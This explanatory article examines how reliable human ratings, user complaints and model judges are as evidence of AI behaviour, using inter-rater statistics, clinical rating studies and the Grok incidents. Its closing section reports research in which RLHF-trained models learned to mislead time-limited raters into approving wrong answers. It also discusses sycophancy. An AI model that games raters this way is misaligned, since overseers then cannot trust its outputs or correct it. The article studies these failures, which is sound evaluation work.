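# How far human ratings and user reports can be trusted as evidence of an AI model's behaviour

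## What does a report about a model's behaviour tell us?

Chatbots, coding assistants and other products built on large language models hold far more conversations than any team of people could read. So most beliefs about how a model behaves, such as that it flatters users, refuses too much or has got worse since the spring, rest on what somebody reported. The report may be a score from a paid rater, a click on a thumbs-down button, a complaint on a forum, or a remark by an employee in a meeting.

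A report about a model's behaviour depends partly on the model and partly on the person reporting it. The methods for separating these two influences are older than language models and come mostly from psychology, medicine and software testing.

### Who reports, and what each of them sees

Developers and researchers recruit raters, usually for pay, to score or compare a model's outputs under written instructions. A rater typically sees one reply, or two side by side, to a stranger's question. Many raters can look at the same reply, which makes their scores easy to compare. But a rater has to guess what the stranger wanted and never learns whether the advice worked.

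Who does the rating also matters. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, consider who should identify text in a model's output that demeans social groups. Sociolinguists would be skilled at spotting linguistic patterns, and members of the groups concerned would have experience of such language. Crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, would probably cost least but might need more training.

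Testers spend hours or days trying to make a model fail, so they find behaviour that an ordinary user might never meet. Their findings are poor evidence of how often that behaviour happens. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) illustrates this with an old study of nine large IBM software products. About a third of the faults in that study each caused a failure, on average, once in roughly 5,000 years. A hundred such faults together produce 0.02 failures a year, while a single fault that causes a failure every five years produces 0.2. A tester's long list of faults may therefore matter less to customers than one recurring complaint.

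Users see the model over weeks, in their own work, and they know what they wanted from it. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, collected the complaints and corrections that people make during real conversations. A second model classified 47.9% of them as applying to anyone who asked the same question. The rest were personal, as when someone asks for a pasta recipe and later objects that it should be vegan. A human annotator reviewed 165 of the model's classifications and judged 86.1% of them correct.

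The feedback also helped models repair their replies. A large model revising the faulty replies dealt with the user's complaint in 70% of cases without seeing the feedback and in 89% with it. For a small model, the figures were 26% and 53%. Part of this gain is to be expected, since a model that knows the complaint can address it directly. The figures are also rough, because a machine judge assessed the revisions and agreed only weakly with a human on the real conversations. However, feedback also helped where the researchers had planted the errors, and there the judge agreed well with a human. So users notice real faults that a model does not find on its own. Their reports are still selective, as Zhao points out, because the people who complain are not a random sample of users.

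A stakeholder assessment is a judgement of a model by people who have an interest in it or are affected by it. Employees of the developer, or of a company that has bought the product, often see more than any user does, including internal versions, test results and other people's complaints, but they also have a stake in the answer. Some of the people with most at stake never interact with the model, such as an applicant whose CV it ranked or a patient whose letter it drafted. They see a consequence, often without knowing that a model was involved.

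### Four statements about one reply

Take an invented exchange. A woman writes to her clinic's chat assistant that she forgot her blood-pressure tablet yesterday, and asks whether to take two today. The assistant replies that she should not double the dose and should take today's tablet at the usual time. It adds that a simple reminder would have prevented the problem. She is annoyed, and she tells the clinic four things:

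- "It told me that a simple reminder would have prevented this." (an observation)
- "It was rude." (a judgement)
- "You've switched to a cheaper model." (a causal claim)
- "Your older patients will find this cold." (a prediction about others)

The clinic can settle the observation by opening the log. Either the sentence is there or it is not.

A log cannot settle the judgement. The woman is the best authority on whether the reply offended her, and the most the clinic can do is ask her again next week to see whether the feeling was stable. To judge whether the reply was rude in a sense that others could apply, someone first has to write that sense down. Wallach and colleagues describe doing this for demeaning text by narrowing the broad idea to an explicit definition, then naming indicators that a reader can count, such as a comparison of a social group to an animal. For rudeness, an indicator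 might be "blames the user for the problem she asked about", which the reply to the woman does. A colleague may still object that this is a bad definition of rudeness, and counting indicators cannot resolve that objection.

The woman does not have the evidence needed to support the causal claim. The clinic's deployment records would show whether it changed models. If it did, somebody would still have to ask the old and new models her question many times, because a model can give different answers to the same question.

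Software maintainers have long dealt with reports that give the user's theory instead of what happened. GNU's *Understanding Bug Reporting*, a manual page for the text editor Emacs, describes a user who opens a file and sees the editor display "I feel pretty today". The user knows that the file is large and so reports, "I visited a large file." Suppose the true cause is a letter z in the file's name. The maintainers try a large file with no z in its name, see nothing odd, and can't guess what to try next, because the report left out the name. Teaching slides from the University of Edinburgh encourage users to attempt a diagnosis, as long as they keep it completely separate from the account of what happened.

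To check the prediction, the clinic would show the reply to older patients and record how they react. The woman's own reaction counts as one data point only if she is an older patient herself. How accurately people predict others' reactions is a separate empirical question.

Courts draw a similar line. Under Rule 602 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, a witness may testify only about matters of which she has personal knowledge. Rule 701 limits a non-expert's opinions to those that are based on her own perception and need no specialised knowledge. Under North Carolina's version of the personal knowledge rule, such knowledge includes the witness's reactions and the inferences she drew from what she observed, according to the UNC School of Government's *Personal Knowledge*. The woman could testify about the sentence and her annoyance, but the court would want the person who keeps the records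 to testify about the change of model. A developer need not be so strict, since a wrong theory about the cause can still be a sign that something changed.

Everyday complaints often combine several kinds of statement in one word. "It lied to me" combines an observation (the reply contained a false sentence) with a causal claim (the model produced it despite having the right answer). A log and a reference book can confirm the observation. The causal claim is a hypothesis about what happened inside the model, and the user has no special access to that.

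### The model and the software around it

The woman dealt with the model only through the clinic's product. That product would have had a system prompt (standing instructions that the operator writes and the user usually does not see) and settings that control how the model picks its words. It may also have had a search tool for the clinic's documents, a memory of earlier chats, filters, and a router that chooses which model answers a question. Zhao counts most of these, along with the model's weights (the numbers set by training), as part of what is being assessed, and notes that changing the configuration can invalidate earlier evidence.

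The report "the assistant blames patients" can thus be true of the product but false of the model. For example, the clinic may have written a prompt that requires a remark about reminders in every reply on medication. Conversely, raters who score a model on its own may record harmful replies that a filter would have stopped before any customer saw them.

In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic remarks on the social network X and called itself "MechaHitler". The people who reported this described the behaviour correctly, but their reports did not establish its cause. According to xAI, an outdated instruction had slipped into the system prompt and led the bot to mirror the tone of the posts around it, as The Decoder reported in *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's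 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes a company statement that dates the change to about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7. xAI stressed that the change was "independent of the underlying language model", as quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *xAI apologizes for Grok's extremist antisemitic posts*.

That account comes from the party with the most to gain from it. Even if it correctly explains why the behaviour started when it did, the behaviour still depended partly on the model, since a different model given the same instruction might have written something else.

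In the same month, users and independent testers found that a newer model, Grok 4, tended to look up Musk's opinions before answering on contested subjects. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that this time xAI edited the prompt and also said that a fix to the underlying model was coming. By the company's own account, the prompt was only part of the problem. Nobody could have distinguished the two cases from the users' reports.

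You can tell them apart by changing one component and keeping the others the same. GNU asks Emacs users to restart the editor without any personal customisations and repeat their steps; if the fault returns, the customisations did not cause it. A chatbot user can do the equivalent by asking the same question in a new conversation with memory switched off. Someone with developer access can also ask it with no system prompt. The wording has to stay identical. Zhao cites work by Sclar and colleagues in which the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, an older model from Meta, differed by as much as 76 percentage points between prompt formats with the same meaning.

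### Reliability and validity

Suppose the clinic now hires raters to score a thousand replies for rudeness. Reliability is how far repeated or independent reports on the same thing give the same result. Validity is how far a report measures what people take it to measure. (Engineers use "reliability" differently: in Zhao's paper it is the probability that a service runs without failure, which is a property of the product and not of the people judging it.)

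A measure can give consistent results without measuring what it is meant to measure. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 language models as judges, which stand in for human raters by picking the better of two replies. Two of the judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored above 0.95 for agreement with themselves on repeated runs, where 1 is perfect. Both also favoured replies based on their position. The researchers showed every pair in both orders, so a fair judge should pick each position half the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash was off by 12.5 percentage points and Qwen by 19.2, so one position won about 69% of Qwen's verdicts. Norman and colleagues point out that a judge that always chose the first reply would have perfect repeatability and the largest possible bias. The high repeatability is also less impressive than it looks, because the researchers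 ran every judge at a setting that removes most of the randomness from its output.

People can go wrong in the same way. If the clinic's instructions lead every rater to treat short replies as curt, the raters will agree closely because they are all judging length.

*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) gives the standard view that high reliability is necessary for high validity but not sufficient. Scores that vary at random cannot track rudeness or anything else. Raters may also disagree because different things offend them, and that disagreement need not be error. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) links random error to low reliability and systematic error, or bias, to low validity. Adding more raters will average out the random error but will not remove a bias that they all share.

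A second reporter can expose a bias that repeated reports from the first would not. In *RAudit* (2026), two machine judges, GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5.2, scored the same replies from several models for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user at the expense of accuracy. GPT-4o gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a net score of +30, which classified it as discerning, while GPT-5.2 gave it −11, which classified it as sycophantic. Both judges classified two other models the same way. *RAudit* treats the stronger judge as more reliable, which is plausible, but the disagreement alone shows only that at least one verdict was wrong.

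We need evidence from outside the scores to decide which one it is. For a plain fact, such as whether a sentence occurred, a log is enough. Something like rudeness, Wallach and colleagues note, has no directly observable label that everyone agrees on, so the case for validity has to draw on several kinds of evidence. That case also has to be made again when the setting changes, because a rudeness scale that works for a clinic may be useless for a comedy-writing tool.

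### What one flag is worth

Even a careful, unbiased rater makes mistakes, and when a behaviour is rare, mistaken reports of it can outnumber correct ones. We can work this out using the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of getting the report if the behaviour occurred, divided by the probability of getting it if the behaviour did not occur.

Suppose that 1 in 1,000 replies blames the user. A rater flags 90% of these replies (the rater's sensitivity) and 2% of the rest. The rater's specificity, the share of clean replies left unflagged, is therefore 98%. The likelihood ratio of a flag is 0.90 / 0.02 = 45, meaning that a reply that blames the user is 45 times as likely to be flagged as one that does not.

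Now give the rater 100,000 replies. Of these, 100 blame the user and 99,900 are clean. The rater flags 90 of the 100, and also flags 2% of the clean ones, which is 1,998. That makes 2,088 flags, of which 90 are right, or about 4%. The same result follows from odds, since the odds after a report equal the odds before it times the likelihood ratio:

$$\frac{1}{999} \times 45 \approx 0.045, \quad \text{a probability of about } 4.3\%.$$

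The rater's flag raised the chance that a reply blames the user from 0.1% to 4.3%. But the claim "our rater found 2,088 replies that blame the user" would overstate the number by a factor of about twenty.

The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on how common the behaviour is. For a rater who catches 90% of real cases and wrongly flags 2% of other replies, the share is 4.3% if the behaviour occurs in 1 of 1,000 replies, 31% at 1 in 100 and 83% at 1 in 10. The share also depends much more on false alarms than on misses. At 1 in 1,000, catching every real case would raise it only from 4.3% to 4.8%, while cutting false alarms to 0.2% would raise it to 31%.

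User complaints can be strong evidence of a behaviour even when few of the people who meet it complain. Suppose that 1% of users who meet the behaviour complain of it, and that 1 in 10,000 of those who do not meet it complain anyway. A complaint then has a likelihood ratio of 100, more than twice that of the rater's flag. The absence of a complaint is almost no evidence that the behaviour did not occur, since nearly all users are silent whether or not they have met it.

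A second rater can help a lot if they have the same error rates as the first and err independently. When both flag a case, the two likelihood ratios multiply to give 45 × 45 = 2,025, and the probability that the case is real rises to 67%. In the batch of 100,000, both raters flag 81 of the real cases and only about 40 of the clean ones.

Independence here has an exact meaning. Salinas and Stanford (2024), in *Conditional independence as a statistical assessment of evidence integration processes*, state it as

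$$P(A, B \mid C) = P(A \mid C)\,P(B \mid C),$$

where A and B are the two reports and C is whether the behaviour occurred. Two good raters will of course tend to flag the same replies, because both respond to the real cases. The condition is that among the clean replies, a flag from one makes a flag from the other no more likely, and likewise among the real cases. It is not enough that the raters never spoke to each other. If both regard any short refusal as an accusation, both will flag the same innocent refusals.

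Medical statisticians account for such overlap with a covariance term. In *A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test*, the chance that two tests both flag a healthy patient is the product of their false-alarm rates plus this covariance. The paper represents moderate dependence by setting the covariance halfway between zero and its maximum, and does the same for patients who have the disease. The table applies that setting to the two raters and also shows some simpler cases.

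| How the second rater's errors relate to the first's | Real cases both flag | Clean replies both flag | Share of double flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 81 | 40 | 67% |
| Second repeats a quarter of the first's false flags | 81 | 500 | 14% |
| Covariance halfway to its maximum | 86 | 1,019 | 8% |
| Identical | 90 | 1,998 | 4% |

If the second rater repeats just one in four of the first rater's false alarms, most of the gain from a second opinion is lost. You can't detect this from how often the raters agree, because a shared bias raises agreement. Zhao makes the same point about judges in general, human or machine.

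*A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* treats independence between disease tests as a reasonable assumption only when the tests rely on different biology, such as a visible lesion and a genetic assay. In the clinic, the nearest equivalent would be a different kind of evidence from a rater's impression. If two raters from the same pool have flagged a reply for blaming the patient, searching the log for the offending sentence is likely to add more than asking a third rater.

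## How far do raters agree, and what does their disagreement mean?

Suppose the clinic asks two raters to read the same 100 replies and flag any that blame the patient. Both raters flag the same 5 replies and pass the same 85. Each rater also flags 5 replies that the other passes, so they agree on 90 of the 100.

Most of this agreement would have arisen by chance. Each rater flagged 10 replies and passed 90. Had they scattered those verdicts at random, both would have flagged a given reply 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1) and both would have passed it 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), so they would have agreed on 82% of replies. Cohen's kappa, a standard correction for chance, measures how much of the remaining 18 points the raters achieved:

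$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.90 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.44,$$

where $p_o$ is the share of replies on which the raters agreed (0.90) and $p_e$ is the share on which random verdicts would have matched (0.82). Kappa is 1 if the raters always agree, 0 if they agree only as often as chance would produce, and negative if they agree less often than that. The raw counts point the same way. At least one rater flagged 15 of the replies, and the two agreed on only 5 of those.

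Kappa depends on how common flags are as well as on the raters. If the raters had both flagged the same 45 replies, both passed another 45 and again split on 10, they would still agree on 90%, but chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.80. So kappas from two sets of replies are hard to compare unless the behaviour is about equally common in both. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) points out that if 95% of items carry the same label, two raters who guess at that rate will agree 90.5% of the time, so observed agreement of 90% is slightly worse than guessing. The paper also cites a survey of 135 papers on machine-generated text, only 18% of which included any analysis of agreement.

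Krippendorff's alpha works from disagreement instead:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e},$$

where $D_o$ is the average disagreement between ratings of the same reply and $D_e$ is the average disagreement between ratings drawn at random from the whole set. For the clinic's two raters, alpha is 0.45, almost the same as kappa. Its advantage is flexibility. It can handle any number of raters and missing ratings, and the analyst can choose how much each disagreement counts, so that on a five-point scale a 4 against a 5 matters less than a 1 against a 5.

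For numerical scores, researchers often use the intraclass correlation (ICC). In the version that matters here, it is the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between the replies:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{replies}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{replies}} + \sigma^2_{\text{raters}} + \sigma^2_{\text{residual}}}.$$

The rater term covers each rater's general strictness or leniency, and the residual covers everything else, including disagreements about particular replies. The ICC is the share of variance that comes from differences between the replies, so it falls when the replies are about equally good. Small differences between raters then account for most of the variance.

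The average of several raters' scores is more reliable than one rater's score. If a single rater's ICC is $r$, the average of $k$ such raters has an ICC of $kr / (1 + (k-1)r)$. *k-Rater Reliability* (2022) gives a reliability of about 0.94 for the average of 13 people's scores on a word-similarity task. The formula implies a reliability of only about 0.55 for one person's scores. A high figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it describes one rater or the average of many.

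### Three psychiatrists and one rubric

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) tested how well experts agree when they have good instructions. The researchers wrote messages from imaginary users about subjects ranging from suicidal thoughts to ADHD, varying how severe the problem was and how openly the user described it. Four models (GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2) generated 90 replies each.

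Three certified psychiatrists then scored all 360 replies on eight five-point scales, without knowing which model had written each reply. The scales included correctness, empathy, severity of potential harm, and "boundaries and ethical disclaimers", meaning how clearly a reply conveys the model's limits and the need for professional help. Every point on every scale had a written description. Before scoring, the psychiatrists spent 90 minutes going through the scales and discussing practice ratings. Afterwards, each gave a 45- to 60-minute interview.

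The three psychiatrists agreed poorly on all eight scales. The intraclass correlation (ICC) for a single rater ranged from 0.087 for boundaries to 0.295 for active listening, and values below 0.40 are poor under a widely used guideline. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raised the ICCs to between 0.22 and 0.56. For boundaries, alpha was −0.20, which means that two scores for the same reply differed more, on average, than two scores drawn at random from the whole set.

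This negative figure comes largely from one disagreement. Psychiatrist C gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2 for boundaries, while Psychiatrist A's scores were spread over 3, 4 and 5. C gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 replies that A scored 4. In the interviews, C explained that a reply earned a high score only if it explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. A required only that the reply suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy.

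Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists hold different clinical philosophies. Psychiatrist A asked first whether a reply could hurt someone, B asked whether it would lead the person to seek help, and C gave most weight to the user's cultural context. The researchers doubt that more training would have reduced the disagreement. The raters had already trained together, and the differences that emerged in their interviews came more from principle than from misunderstanding. Psychiatrist B also said that there is no objective test for a good response.

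Another explanation for the boundaries scores is that the rubric had no place for the typical reply. Under the rubric, a 2 has no disclaimer and oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans, while a 4 clearly states the model's role and recommends professional care when needed. A reply that recommends a doctor but never mentions being an AI fits neither description. C seems to have based the score on the missing disclaimer, and A on the referral. If the psychiatrists had instead answered two separate questions, whether the reply says it comes from an AI and whether it recommends professional help, they would probably have agreed on nearly every answer. They would still have disagreed about whether a reply needs to say it comes from an AI, but that is a single policy question that someone could settle once instead of 360 times.

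The study also can't separate each philosophy from the individual rater, because only one person represents each. The low ICCs may partly reflect how similar the replies were, since the psychiatrists' scores were on average only about half a point from the mean of the three. The conclusion in the text that C saw the replies as the most dangerous depends on reading a high score on the harm scales as more harm, but in the rubric a 5 means no foreseeable harm. If the rubric is right, C saw the replies as less dangerous than the other two raters did, and so wasn't consistently strict.

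The psychiatrists disagreed more about replies on suicidal thoughts, where scores deviated from the mean by 0.60 points, than about replies on ADHD, where they deviated by 0.46. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap (p = 0.02). Jafari and colleagues stress that disagreement was greatest over suicide and self-harm, but the psychiatrists disagreed just as much about replies on hallucinations. It seems safer to say that severe conditions produced more disagreement than mild ones, and even that holds only for this panel. The researchers call the study an existence proof and ask for replications.

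### How other clinicians compare

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports on a similar task, in which psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies involving serious mental health situations. They agreed 71–77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable or undesirable, which OpenAI describes as fair reliability.

The post doesn't report agreement corrected for chance, and the correction could be large. If the clinicians judged half of the replies desirable, 71–77% agreement would give a kappa of 0.42 to 0.54. If they judged four in five desirable, kappa would be only 0.09 to 0.28. OpenAI could resolve this by publishing how many replies fell into each category.

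HealthBench is an OpenAI benchmark in which physicians decide whether a model's reply to a health question meets a written criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these decisions by 186 physicians. At least two physicians judged each of 29,511 cases (one reply paired with one criterion), and they disagreed on 22.5% of them. Since the physicians marked the criterion as met 77% of the time, two of them would agree on about 65% of cases by chance, so kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is roughly 0.36.

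| Who rated what | Form of the verdict | Raw agreement | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clinic's two raters (invented) | Flag or pass | 90% | Kappa 0.44 |
| OpenAI's clinicians | Desirable or undesirable | 71–77% | Unpublished; kappa 0.42–0.54 if half the replies were desirable, 0.09–0.28 if four in five were |
| HealthBench physicians, from Borgohain and Mariathas | Criterion met or not met | 77.5% | Kappa about 0.36 (calculated from the pass rate) |
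| Psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues | Score from 1 to 5 | 32–38% gave identical scores, depending on the pair | Alpha 0.15 over all scales |

The psychiatrists' raw agreement is much lower than the other groups', partly because they had five options and the others had two. The corrected figures are closer together, though alpha on a five-point scale and kappa on a yes-or-no question are still not directly comparable. No group of clinicians in the table agrees nearly enough for one person's judgment to represent the profession's.

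HealthBench itself measures agreement with macro-F1 instead. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a benchmark that uses the same measure, describes it as the equally weighted average of two accuracy scores (F1), one for "met" and one for "not met". A rater therefore can't do well just by getting the common verdict right. For the clinic's two raters, F1 is 0.50 for flags and 0.94 for passes, so macro-F1 is 0.72. The same verdicts score 0.90 on raw agreement and 0.44 on kappa.

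Macro-F1 between the HealthBench physicians ranges from 0.57 to 0.73 across topics, according to Borgohain and Mariathas, and GPT-4.1 scored 0.71 as the automatic grader. The grader therefore agrees with physicians about as well as physicians agree with each other, but that is a low standard.

### How many raters does a reply need?

Evaluations usually collect three to five ratings per item. The psychiatrists' pooled scores had an ICC of 0.269. According to the averaging formula, it would take nine raters to raise that to 0.75, the guideline's threshold for excellent reliability, and 32 raters to reach the same threshold for boundaries. Both estimates hold only if additional psychiatrists would disagree in the same way as the first three.

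Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, describe a simulation they ran with colleagues at Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology. They used real ratings of toxic comments, offensive text and unsafe chatbot conversations to simulate two models, one slightly better than the other. They then varied the number of items from 100 to 50,000 and the number of raters per item from 1 to 500, to see which combinations would reveal the better model.

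One study found that three to five raters per item were often too few and that reliable results often needed more than ten. On a fixed budget, rating more items is generally better for checking a model against the majority verdict, while having more raters per item is better for capturing the range of opinion. With the right balance between items and raters, about 1,000 ratings in total could be enough.

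The clinic could collect 1,000 ratings by having 1,000 replies rated once each, or 100 replies rated ten times each. It should favour more replies if it wants to estimate how often the assistant blames patients, but it needs many people to read the same reply if it wants to find out whether people are divided about the remark on reminders.

In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2026) found that for many common measures, even five to ten responses per item from each model and from the human raters were not enough for a reliable test.

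These simulations treated the ratings of each item as independent of the ratings of every other item. In practice the same people rate many items, and their habits carry over. Suppose that the same $K$ raters score the same $N$ replies. The error variance of the overall average is then roughly

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{replies}}}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{raters}}}{K} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{residual}}}{NK}.$$

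Adding replies shrinks the first and last terms but not the middle one. Psychiatrist A's scores averaged 4.19 and Psychiatrist C's averaged 3.64, and rating more replies would not have closed that gap. *Reliability*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, explains more generally that adding items does not help when the problem is disagreement between raters.

This problem affects a comparison of two models less if the same people rate both, since a strict rater will be strict with both. But a rater who dislikes one model's style will still bias the comparison, and only adding more raters can average that out.

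Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, measured how much these habits matter. They resampled real ratings, keeping track of who gave each one, and compared two simulated models. One followed the human ratings, and the other was the same except that they changed a set share of its responses at random. They then calculated the p-value, which is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the models were equally good. By convention, a result counts as significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

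Ignoring which rater gave which rating made the results look too certain. On a set of chatbot conversations, with 30% of the second model's responses changed, 5,000 ratings gave a p-value for majority-vote accuracy of 0.019 when the researchers ignored the raters' identities and 0.045 when they tracked them. On a set of social media comments, the number of ratings needed for significance rose from 500 to 2,500 once the simulation included the fact that each group of raters had rated a batch of 20 comments.

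The choice of measure mattered even more. When the researchers changed only 20% of the responses and tracked the raters, majority-vote accuracy on the chatbot conversations did not reach significance with any number of ratings up to 50,000. A measure that compared the full spread of ratings reached it with 2,500, from 100 raters on each of 25 conversations. On the social media comments, by contrast, majority-vote accuracy did best with a single rater per comment. So a rule such as "use ten raters" is at most a starting point, and the clinic would do better to run a pilot and use those ratings to calculate how many raters it needs.

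### Do raters agree with themselves?

A rater who sees the same reply twice may judge it differently each time. Haldar and Hockenmaier note that existing benchmarks of generated text contain no data on how consistent human raters are with themselves. HealthBench has no such data either, because no physician judged the same case twice.

The best figures come from medicine. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists re-examined breast biopsies and repeated their own diagnosis of atypia, a borderline category between normal tissue and cancer, only 53% of the time. In another study the paper cites, agreement between pathologists on such cases was 48%. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that the pathologists disagreed with themselves on borderline cases almost as often as with other experts.

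Inconsistency within raters can look like disagreement between them. If two raters hold the same view of every reply, but each gives the wrong verdict 10% of the time through haste or a misclick, they will agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of replies, provided their mistakes are independent. Each will also agree with herself on 82% of replies if she rates them again. Someone who saw only the 18% disagreement between the raters might wrongly conclude that they have different standards.

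The clinic can check for this by mixing old replies into a rater's later batches. If a rater agrees with herself 97% of the time and with her colleague 82% of the time, carelessness can't account for most of their disagreement. The repeats should come late enough that she doesn't remember her first answers, or she will look more consistent than she is.

### Error or real difference?

Researchers have traditionally treated disagreement between raters as error. They assume that each reply has a correct verdict, which some raters miss and a majority vote or an average will usually recover. Other researchers argue that people who disagree about whether a joke is offensive may both be reporting accurately, and that taking the majority verdict discards that information. Each view is sometimes right, and we can partly find out which one applies to a given set of ratings.

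Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians disagreed more often when a HealthBench question was unclear than when the medicine itself was uncertain. Separate panels of physicians had labelled some of the questions by the kind of uncertainty they involved. The raters disagreed on 28.0% of cases in which information was missing or the wording was ambiguous, compared with 13.4% when the question was clear but the medicine was uncertain, and 13.2% when there was no uncertainty.

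This suggests that some of the disagreement would disappear if the physicians had more information. For example, two physicians who don't know whether a patient is pregnant may guess differently. But the labels explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. The researchers also didn't add the missing facts and ask the physicians again, which would be a much stronger test.

A persistent pattern across items is evidence of a real difference between raters, because random error would not be so consistent. Psychiatrist C, for example, almost always scored replies low for boundaries. The HealthBench physicians showed little consistent difference of this kind. Differences in general strictness accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in their verdicts, and discarding the votes of seven outliers lowered the rate of disagreement by just 0.06 percentage points. Replacing the strictest and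 most lenient physicians would therefore do very little to reduce disagreement.

The criterion accounted for another 15.8%, and Borgohain and Mariathas treat the remaining 81.8% as noise specific to the case. This overstates the noise, because their statistical model has no separate term for the reply. The 81.8% therefore also includes real differences in quality between replies, and the physicians agreed on some of these.

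To find differences between groups, researchers need many raters per item and a record of who they are. Few datasets have both. In the DICES (Diversity in Conversational AI Evaluation for Safety) dataset, 123 people from varied backgrounds each rated all 350 chatbot conversations. Jafari and colleagues report that demographic factors systematically predicted disagreement about safety in DICES. The D3code dataset has ratings of offensiveness from 4,309 people in 21 countries.

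With ratings like these, a researcher can compare the average scores of, say, older and younger raters. She can then repeatedly split the raters into two groups at random and see how often the random groups differ as much as the real ones. If they rarely do, age is related to the ratings. She should also check the result with new raters, because anyone who tries enough ways of dividing 123 people will find a gap by luck. She couldn't do any of this with three to five anonymous ratings per item.

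Two groups of raters can differ without either being wrong. Only older people's ratings are direct evidence of whether a joke offends older people, for example. But whether a reply states a safe dose has a correct answer, and a group can get it wrong even if its members all agree. Group averages are also a poor guide to individuals' ratings, since most of the disagreement can be within each group even when the averages differ.

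When raters really disagree, their average score can describe a view that none of them holds. Where Psychiatrist A gave a reply 4 for boundaries and Psychiatrist C gave it 2, the mean is 3. The rubric defines 3 as a partial disclaimer in a reply that is still somewhat too directive, and neither psychiatrist judged the reply that way. Jafari and colleagues recommend preserving the spread of scores and stating whose standards a system follows. Someone still has to decide how the chatbot should behave, but they can then compare A's standard with C's before choosing.

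### When agreement misleads

If all three psychiatrists had agreed, that would not have shown they were right, because they all trained in the United States and might have shared a bias common among American psychiatrists.

Raters may also agree because they asked the same chatbot. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) reports on a five-minute survey that researchers ran on two crowdworking platforms. They flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Amazon Mechanical Turk as using language models. Both groups were based in the United States and had approval ratings above 98% for earlier work, so a good record on the platform did little to rule out language model use.

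These samples were small, with 50 people on Prolific and 49 on Mechanical Turk. Allowing for chance, the true rates could be anywhere from about 2% to 19% on Prolific and from about 70% to 93% on Mechanical Turk, so the gap between the platforms is still far too large to be luck. The detection method will also have made errors. The participants were answering a survey, not rating a model's outputs. People who only click a score may have less reason to consult a chatbot than people who write an answer, or they may find it easier to hand over the whole job.

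This could produce high agreement even if no rater judged any reply. Suppose 83.7% of a pool of raters copy their verdicts from the same chatbot, which flags 10% of replies and always gives the same answer to the same reply. The rest flag 10% of replies at random. Two raters picked from this pool have a 70% chance (0.837²) of both copying, in which case they always agree. Otherwise they agree 82% of the time by chance. Overall agreement is about 95% and kappa is 0.70, well above any kappa in the table.

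If the chatbot is good at the task, its verdicts could be useful. But the clinic would be paying for the opinions of many people and getting repeated output from a single model. It would be worse if that were the model the clinic wanted to evaluate.

Duplicate accounts can have a similar effect, because if one person runs several accounts, ten ratings may contain far fewer than ten opinions. In the same experiment, 40.8% of the Mechanical Turk participants connected from closely related internet addresses, while none of those on Prolific did. *A Penny for Your Prompts* treats this as a possible sign of coordination.

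The clinic should therefore be suspicious if agreement on a subjective question is unusually high, particularly among anonymous raters paid by the task. It can compare their verdicts with those of a few supervised raters. It can also include some replies whose right verdict it already knows, ideally ones that popular chatbots misjudge.

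## How often do raters miss what a model did?

Suppose the clinic hides 100 replies containing a wrong dose among its usual ones. If a rater flags 70 of the 100, her sensitivity to wrong doses is about 70%. This test works only for questions that have a right answer, so it can cover doses but not tone.

### Three minutes to check an answer

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how many wrong answers people approve when time is short. For a reading task, they hired 35 people, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students. Each rater saw a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), two possible answers, and a model's choice with an argument for it. The rater had three minutes to decide whether the model was right. For a programming task, ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes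 to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests. Raters in both tasks earned more money for correct verdicts.

Panels of three to five people with no time limit decided the correct answers to the reading questions. A program counted as correct only if it passed a full set of tests, 34 on average.

The raters judged outputs from two small models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers usually collect people's ratings of outputs and train a separate model, the reward model, to imitate those ratings. They then train the original model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. If people tend to approve a certain kind of wrong answer, the reward model will probably score it highly, and training can make such answers more common.

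| Task, and what the training rewarded | Wrong answers approved, before → after | All verdicts that were mistaken, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading: a reward model built from ratings of similar answers | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
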